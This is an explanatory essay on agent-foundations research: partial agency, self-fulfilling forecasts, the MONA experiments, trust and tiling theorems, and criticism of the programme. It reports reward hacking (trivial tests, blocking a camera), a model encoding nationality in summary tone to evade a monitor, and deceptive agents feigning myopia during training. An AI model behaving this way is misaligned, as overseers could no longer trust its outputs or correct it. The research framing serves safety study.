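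One reader would have been very surprised to see training produce a goal about a memory location, since such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer. The reader argued that training tends to find goals that are simple to state in terms of a model's inputs, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain and not a concern for spreading their DNA. Dai answered that the simpler goals wouldn't score as well on diverse data, so enough training might still lead to the dangerous one. Another reader described a system that starts out wanting accurate answers but, as it keeps learning about the world, notices that they always coincide with certain bits in memory. Its goal then gradually shifts from the answers to the bits, perhaps long after training has ended.

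Demski thought the first reply was probably right, but conceded Dai's main point, that a system can be myopic and still change the world to fit its answer. The argument about supervised learning therefore explains only part of the merchant's behaviour. It shows why a predictor wouldn't dye today's cloth to make tomorrow's easier to judge, but not whether it would dye today's cloth to match today's answer.

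### Which kind of agency to expect

Before writing the sequence, Demski tended to expect full agency in the long run, because an agent with almost any goal does better by using every channel it has. On that view, an engineer who tries to make an AI ignore a channel is working against immense pressure and will probably fail, so alignment research should concentrate on understanding full agents and giving them the right goals.

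*Partial Agency* tentatively reverses this. To learn, a system has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time. Learning therefore happens in episodes, and effects beyond an episode earn no credit. Reinforcement learning extends feedback further but usually discounts distant rewards, which still creates a boundary, though a softer one. Demski concluded that selection processes favour partial agency by default, and knew of no learning method that rewards full agency.

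This matters for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. One approach is to carefully balance a full optimiser's incentives so that it doesn't care whether anyone presses its off switch. If Demski is right, it may be easier to find a training process that never rewards interfering with the switch. Demski hoped that some version of corrigibility would come as naturally as fitting beliefs to the world, but the sequence describes no such training process.

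Readers doubted that the default would hold for capable systems. One pointed out that a full agent might behave myopically during training to survive it, and that full agency might be simpler for a network to encode. Demski replied that if training penalises manipulation, manipulators eventually lose, however simple they are. His reply addresses simplicity but not deception, because a deceptive agent avoids manipulation for as long as training can penalise it. Shah thought that a model able to reason could work this out for itself, and would move towards full agency if it had long-range goals. Demski claimed only that training can favour partial agency as long as "the rules of the game remain intact".

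### Learning to predict and learning to act

Demski's case for the default depends on a difference between two things that people call optimisation. *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes a selection process as one that can try many options, score each of them and keep the best, as in a search for good network weights. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and every decision along it counts. The two often occur together. A chess program, for example, controls a real game by searching through imagined ones.

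An agent that learns while acting is a controller, so it doesn't see how the actions it didn't take would have scored. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) is about how such an agent can use feedback to improve its strategy. Predictions are easy to improve, because the outcome shows which prediction was wrong and which way to adjust it. Actions are harder, because an action at step 12 may not affect the reward until step 32, and that reward doesn't show what another action would have produced. For example, if a company makes $100,000 in a quarter, that figure alone doesn't show whether to reward or punish its chief executive.

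A common solution is actor-critic learning. The critic learns to predict total future reward, and the actor learns from whether that prediction rises or falls after each action, so learning to act depends on learning to predict. Policy-gradient methods seem to avoid this dependence by crediting every earlier action with each reward, but they need the agent to keep returning to the same situations so that the mistakes average out. Demski remarks that in real life the averaging could take until the heat death of the universe.

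If acting always depends on prediction, an agent needs a predictive part that its own goals cannot corrupt. John Holland's classifier systems of the 1970s show how this can fail. Small rules passed credit to one another for useful work, and parasitic rules gained credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing. An agent that used every available channel would also distort its own beliefs to serve its goals, ruining the predictive part that made it effective. Demski conjectured on these grounds that no learning process rewards full agency, but he labelled the post "slightly crazy" and did not give the conjecture a high probability. Evolution is a difficult case for the conjecture because it improves behaviour directly, without a separate predictor. However, it does this by letting organisms die, so an organism cannot use it to learn during its own lifetime.

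### An attempt at a definition

In October 2019 Demski tried to define myopia precisely. Suppose an agent makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards, and let fₙ(i) be the weight that decision n gives to reward i. An ordinary agent uses the same weights throughout, so fₙ(i) doesn't depend on n and all its decisions serve one goal. Demski calls an agent myopic if no single set of weights fits all its decisions. In the extreme case, absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so each decision serves only its own reward.

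Absolute myopia rules out sacrificing one answer to improve the next, but not self-fulfilling prophecies, which earn their reward on the current question. A second definition covers them by calling an agent myopic if it refuses some Pareto improvements, meaning changes that raise some rewards and lower none. But this definition specifies only what a myopic agent fails to do, not what it aims at. About five months after a reader complained of still having no idea what myopia meant, Demski replied that any definition so far, including these, was probably "too hasty".

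### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The sequence's best-known post is a parable about self-fulfilling prophecies, centred on a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. Its inventor expects every household to use it for questions about the weather, politics and science. An intern worries that if it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and drive the price up. The inventor insists that the machine is only an impartial observer. The intern replies that several forecasts might each come true if the machine gave them, so something has to determine which one it gives, and a machine built to minimise error might give whichever one makes people most predictable.

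A small example shows the problem. Suppose that reporting probability p for an event makes its true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The predictor earns the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so scores closer to zero are better. The only accurate report is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. A report of 0.85 makes the true probability 0.71, and its expected score is

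0.71 × ln 0.85 + 0.29 × ln 0.15 = −0.666.

This report is wrong by 14 percentage points but still scores better, because it makes the event easier to predict. The best reports are about 0.835 and 0.165. The predictor benefits equally from making the event likely or unlikely, rather than leaving it at even odds.

A predictor that ignores its own influence instead moves its report towards the observed frequency. If it reports 0.85 and the event happens 71% of the time, it moves to 0.71. The event then happens 62.6% of the time, so it moves to 0.626, and so on down to 0.5. Full optimisation moves the report away from the accurate answer. At a report of 0.6, for example, the true probability is 0.56. Raising the report would worsen the score if that probability stayed fixed, but it also raises the probability, which improves the score by more. A stop-gradient removes this second channel, so the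 predictor only adjusts its report to be more accurate.

#### What scoring rules can and cannot do

The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. This guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect events. John McCarthy listed that assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation when forecasts do affect events. It also gives a simple class of rules that avoid this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

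*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), which cites *Partial Agency*, goes further. It calls a forecast a fixed point if it stays accurate once announced, like the 0.5 above. It proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one fixed point, yet another report scores better. It also shows that if the effect of forecasts on events is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point short of certainty is the best report.

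The errors can be large. Under the quadratic score, another standard rule, the forecaster in the example above scores best by reporting complete certainty, although the true probability is then only 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes under this rule, with 948 randomly generated ways the forecast could influence the outcome. The best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

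For events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a rule has to reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might stand to earn millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level, and when forecasts influence events only weakly, that level grows at least in proportion to the influence.

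Changing the training process works better than changing the score. If each update treats the current true probabilities as fixed, as in the step-by-step example, the predictor can converge only to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several learning methods reach one under suitable conditions. Prediction markets also get close to one if each trader is small. These results support Demski's idea that a learner can ignore a channel because of how it learns, without any change to its goal.

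They don't make the forecasts harmless. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. The log score rates 10% and 90% as equally good, so it gives no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. A predictor that ignores its influence doesn't compare the two. If its first guess is below 60%, it drifts down to 10%, and if above, it drifts up to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the arbitrary first guess determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

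### When hypotheses compete

In February 2020 Demski described a case in which a narrow focus on accuracy makes predictions worse. In his example, a Bayesian predictor's hypotheses are programs that can also write to a diagnostic log that people read. A hypothesis gains only by predicting better than its rivals, so it would get no advantage from a log message that made the world more predictable for all of them, but a large one from a message that caused an event the others had not predicted.

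For example, suppose a hypothesis with a probability of 1% produces a stock tip that moves the market. It gave that movement a probability of 90%, while its rivals gave it 0.1%. Its odds rise 900-fold, from 1:99 to about 9:1. Repeated many times, this gives control of the predictor to hypotheses that make events as surprising as possible to their rivals. Demski compares them to a gene that poisons the air for everyone but harms its carriers slightly less. Evolution could favour such a gene until the species died out. Prediction markets have the same weakness, since anyone who can bet on a public figure's death can profit by arranging it.

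This limits the earlier argument about parasites, which works only if other parts of the system can share the benefit of manipulation. When only the manipulator can benefit, selection favours it. Demski was less sure how far the example applies to neural networks, where training adjusts one set of weights instead of ranking many separate hypotheses. It might apply if a large network behaves like a collection of smaller competing networks, as some researchers have proposed.

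### Training agents to look one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as senior author, tests deliberate myopia. It traces the idea to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act as their overseer would approve, and does not cite Demski. The paper addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, especially hacks that take several steps.

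Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer must give this score without seeing the action's later effects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

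In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash earned reward for writing valid tests for a programming problem and then for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so bad code could earn a high reward. With MONA it earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held over ten training runs of each.

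In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a very low debt-to-income ratio for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but very little disposable income for an English applicant with the same figures. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as is possible without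 using nationality.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. The game ended once a camera saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, as intended. Noisy approval made the myopic agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon still gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

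The method depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model would make from the summary. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned. This fits Demski's account, because the outcome-based score let the model optimise again through the channel that myopia had blocked.

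MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user or writing code that just lists the expected test outputs. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about the action under review. And MONA gives up good plans that the overseer can't understand, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but offered it for later ones whose plans people can no longer check. Even then, it only removes the reward for multi-step hacks. A model that had acquired its own aims might pursue them anyway, which was also Shah's worry about partial agency in 2019.

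## Does this theory help make AI safe? The case for it and the criticism

In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the closing part of *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant argue that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, since these concepts work badly once the agent is part of its world. Developers who still rely on them when they build powerful optimisers will be in a poor position to understand their systems or trust how they will behave. More capable systems won't necessarily clear up the confusion, because evolution produced human brains by brute-force search without understanding anything. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect an AI to cause an accident by being too Bayesian, and they mostly avoid linking their puzzles to particular ways AI could fail.

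Demski and Garrabrant also recommend working on these problems out of curiosity, though they say curiosity isn't the ultimate reason for the work. Someone who asks only what is useful for safety may accept shaky premises to reach firm conclusions sooner, whereas curiosity prompts people to recheck their assumptions.

A reader of *Embedded Agents*, the opening part, asked what percentage of the alignment problem all this represents. Garrabrant gave no figure and said he was trying to find out what the other parts are. He compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Engineers propose a plan, look for faults and fix them, while he tries to accumulate understanding until the problem looks easier. He quoted Hubinger's story about a puzzle in which simple robots have to cross any maze. Hubinger guessed solutions and looked for counterexamples, while Garrabrant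 proved whatever he could about the robots until he had proved a solution.

Demski now makes a more direct case, arguing in his research statement for MATS that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Researchers can state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to a conclusion, though they cannot prove absolute safety without any assumptions. In another version for MATS, he adds that it is hard to generalise from observations of intelligent agents because they can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. He thinks safety arguments mainly lack an account of when one agent can trust another.

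### When one agent can trust another

Demski defines trust as one agent not wanting to modify another when given the chance. The two agents can be the same machine at different times. If the machine's earlier versions trust its later ones, it keeps the relevant properties. Demski calls this tiling because the properties repeat over time, like tiles across a floor.

In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski gives four reasons to study tiling. First, an AI that would remove its safeguards given the chance is in effect an opponent, so designers need safeguards that an AI would choose to keep. Second, the question of whether a person can trust an AI is close to the alignment problem itself. Third, an AI's trust in a person bears on whether it will let people correct it or shut it down. Fourth, a decision theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent, so tiling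 is also a test of theories of rationality.

Most existing theories fail the test. In one thought experiment, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains $45 on average. But an agent that updates on seeing heads expects only to lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, that same agent would want to turn itself into one that pays.

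In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in agents that act only on what they can prove. To build a successor that works the same way, such an agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of the usual kind can prove this about itself. Stuart Armstrong pointed out the same year that the obstacle doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. Demski has since lost interest in the logical approach. He told a reader that he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, under reasonable assumptions, than prove that every action meets some condition.

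#### What the theorems prove

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several tiling results for updateless agents. The easiest concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Suppose one policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron. Under another, the robot only pretends to solder, then does whatever the rewired robot would have done. If the robot's reward depends only on its behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

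Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so no part of the agent has to trust another. They want results that conform to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires trust to be possible even when one agent can't predict the other's actions.

A more realistic agent decides what to do in one situation at a time, while still using the beliefs it had before observing anything. But it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it picks red in the other round with probability q, then it values red at 5q dollars and green at 10(1 − q) dollars. It therefore prefers red whenever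 q is above two-thirds, even though the best policy is to press green twice. An agent with this problem has good reason to modify itself.

The main theorem therefore assumes that there are no such traps, meaning that the action that looks best in one situation is also part of the best pair of actions across two. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's choice in just one other situation. The proof then compares modifying itself with the best ordinary action:

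1. Modifying itself to force a certain later action is worth the same as pretending to do so, given that the agent will take that later action anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this if it knows only that its later self will play its part in the best pair, without knowing what that part is.
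4. Since there are no traps, that part is what the later self would choose on its own. The agent is certain of its own decision rule, so it already expects its later self to choose this way.
5. Self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action now.

The agent trusts its later self because it knows how that self decides, without having to work out the decision. But the third step requires a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, proposes a weaker assumption, which allows the agent to fall short at first if its average shortfall shrinks to zero as it learns.

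The limit on self-modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect to loosen it but not remove it, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

#### Agents that are still thinking

Realistic agents also have logical uncertainty. Logical induction is the obvious tool for this, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues use a variation on Omega's game to illustrate the behavior they want instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should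 ignore the tosses and pay. So an agent should use new information unless it has a good reason not to. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat what they learn by thinking the same way, but don't yet know how to achieve this.

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes another simplification from *Understanding Trust*, which treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are certain. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This suits an embedded agent better, since almost anything it does could affect the hardware it runs on. According to Demski's notes on writing it (2025), the paper grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of an agent could communicate. In the button example, communication might help because an agent that could leave its other self a message could settle on green.

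Demski can imagine researchers completely solving logical uncertainty without learning much about when people can trust AI. Existing models of an AI that learns what people want generally assume that people know their own values. When the AI serves several people, the models also assume that everyone, including the AI, describes the world using the same concepts.

### Whether two minds would share concepts

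Demski's main hope for solving this last problem is *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) by Sam Eisenstat, who also devised the untrollable mathematician. Demski's review, also called *Condensation* (2025), contrasts the theory with ordinary compression. A compressed file is short, but people usually have to unpack it before they can look anything up. Eisenstat asks how to organise information so that questions are easy to answer.

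Demski imagines an information desk with reference notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. Visitors can ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose one question needs 100 pages on fluid mechanics, another needs 100 on population dynamics, and both need the same 50 on differential equations. With a self-contained notebook for each question, the clerk fetches 150 pages for one question and 300 for both. With everything in one notebook, the clerk always fetches 250. With a separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both questions, the clerk fetches 150 for one question and 250 for both. Finding the efficient arrangement therefore involves identifying differential equations as a useful concept.

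Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect arrangements for the same questions approximately correspond to each other. Two minds that organise their knowledge well enough should therefore be able to translate between their concepts. Demski hopes this will lead to definitions of agency and corrigibility that still apply when an AI's concepts change. The result might also help researchers interpret neural networks.

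Demski acknowledges that nearly perfect arrangements don't always exist and that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to produce answers. The theory also depends on visitors asking several questions at once, an assumption that Demski finds hard to justify except by the results it gives. One reader asked why the theory gave any hope for interpretability, given that different kinds of AI might organise information differently. Demski answered that Eisenstat's theorem is at least some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem similarly, since it proves that this happens under some conditions. The theorem doesn't establish whether trained networks meet those conditions. The reader remained pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, because they seemed to need questionable assumptions to prove anything and then left out something crucial, such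 as the amount of computation required.

### Is there a precise theory to find?

Much of the criticism concerns what MIRI used to call highly reliable agent design. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022) identified four arguments for it. The research might prove useful in ways nobody planned, clear up confusion, let people specify an AI precisely, or help them predict what AIs will do. They found that these arguments rest on partly conflicting claims about where the danger lies. *Embedded Curiosities* relies mainly on the argument about clearing up confusion, while the trust papers need something closer to a precise specification.

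In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo questioned whether such precision is possible. He thought that many people in Demski's circle treated rationality like momentum, which has an exact definition and obeys simple laws. In his view, it is probably more like evolutionary fitness, which depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings.

Demski replied that his work didn't depend on this. He didn't believe in one true decision theory or one true notion of intelligence. But he was still confused about what people use those terms to describe, and he thought safety work looked fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted.

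This is a good defence of trying to reduce confusion, since biologists have learned a great deal by reasoning about fitness. It is a weaker defence of the trust theorems. A conclusion such as "this agent never prefers to modify itself" follows only if the theorem's assumptions hold, and if agency is as messy as fitness, they will hold only roughly. Demski accepts that someone has to check what happens in that case, but the theorems so far don't include that check.

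Readers who reviewed *Embedded Agency* on the Alignment Forum praised it mostly for its questions. One called it the first writing on alignment they had read that focused on the right questions, and saw it as a list of what people must work out to understand agents as well as they understand refrigerators. Another had made its terms a basic part of how they thought about AI safety. This suggests that the work reduces confusion, at least for its readers. None of the reviewers mentioned a safety technique that came from it.

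### Would it apply to trained networks?

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. Its advisers doubted that the work would reduce the risks from AI much. They also thought progress had been slow, and Open Philanthropy compared the papers they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. In 2017 it granted MIRI another $3.75 million, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed "Logical Induction" very favourably. That review addressed the criticism of slow progress more than the doubt about whether the work would reduce risk.

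In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Daniel Dewey, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, focused on whether the research would apply to advanced AI. He tentatively put the chance at about one in four. He thought it more promising to have AI systems learn from people how to reason.

The trust theorems give Dewey's doubt some support, because they describe an agent that maximises expected utility according to fixed initial beliefs and is certain of its own decision rule, and no language model fits that description. But Demski and Garrabrant never expected future AIs to resemble their formal examples, and Garrabrant argues that general understanding is more likely to stay useful if the field changes greatly. The work on partial agency suggests that such reasoning can apply to real networks, since it fits the results that Farquhar and colleagues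 got with a language model.

Demski has moved towards the critics' position. He used to look for decision procedures that would be trustworthy across the widest possible range of problems. In his statement for MATS, he explains that he now gives this lower priority and tries to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. His model has two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI, and he asks when one should trust the other. This brings learning into the theory, but training alone doesn't make a network a logical inductor. Demski also tries to guess what advice engineers would get from a finished theory, so that others can test this advice on current systems.

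### Is there time?

Garrabrant acknowledged that agent foundations is more likely to help if advanced AI is still a long way off. Demski thinks focused work could improve the tiling results considerably, but that the results are far from yielding practical advice that isn't already obvious. In late 2024, he knew of nobody else who was still working on tiling, and he thought this was partly because people expected rapid AI progress.

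MIRI had similarly concluded that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, so in January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. It parted with the agent foundations team that June.

The work has since continued in smaller and often temporary settings. Demski worked with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport through AI Safety Camp, a programme that required ten hours a week and didn't pay him. He wrote both trust papers for ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research, and takes on students through MATS. He also mentored at AFFINE's first seminar, which brought thirty participants to the Czech Republic for a month in 2026. The organisers think funding and status already push newcomers towards problems with quick results, so they told participants to avoid experiments and anything they could make significant progress on in a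 month. They plan another seminar for January.

AI may speed up this research. In 2025 Demski considered language models worse than useless for tiling, because they produced convincing but false proofs. By 2026, he told AFFINE, he felt that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" and let him keep making progress. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, has proved a conjecture in number theory that Paul Erdős and two other mathematicians posed in 1966. A mathematician who had worked on the problem for many years found the proof surprising, because it did not use an approach implicit in all work on the subject since 1935. A model can still produce a false proof, but a program such as Lean, which checks every step, can catch the error if someone has stated the theorem in Lean's formal language.

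A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. For example, *Understanding Trust* contains an earlier theorem about the agent that decides one situation at a time, with a valid proof of only a few lines. Demski and his colleagues weren't satisfied with the theorem because it comes close to assuming what they wanted to explain, that the agent considers its own decisions good. They had to think about what trust means to recognize this problem.

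Africa (2026) predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that this kind of judgement would become the bottleneck. Africa expected AI to take over most well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, with mathematics perhaps 6 to 12 months behind, but expected only about a twofold improvement over 18 months in turning vague worries into precise questions. This forecast about precise questions is hard to assess because Africa knew of no good benchmark for that ability and relied mostly on the impressions of people in the field.

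The organisers of AFFINE also expect that finding the right questions will be decisive. *The Plan*, written by a group of alignment researchers, predicts that human understanding will be the main constraint, because people have to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. Both groups specialise in the skill they expect to be scarce, so they have some reason to overrate it. Faster proofs should also help people choose definitions, because one way to judge a definition is to see what follows from it, as Garrabrant and colleagues did with logical induction. If AI can quickly work out what follows from proposed definitions of trust, Demski can discard the bad ones sooner, but he will still have to decide which consequences a good definition should have.
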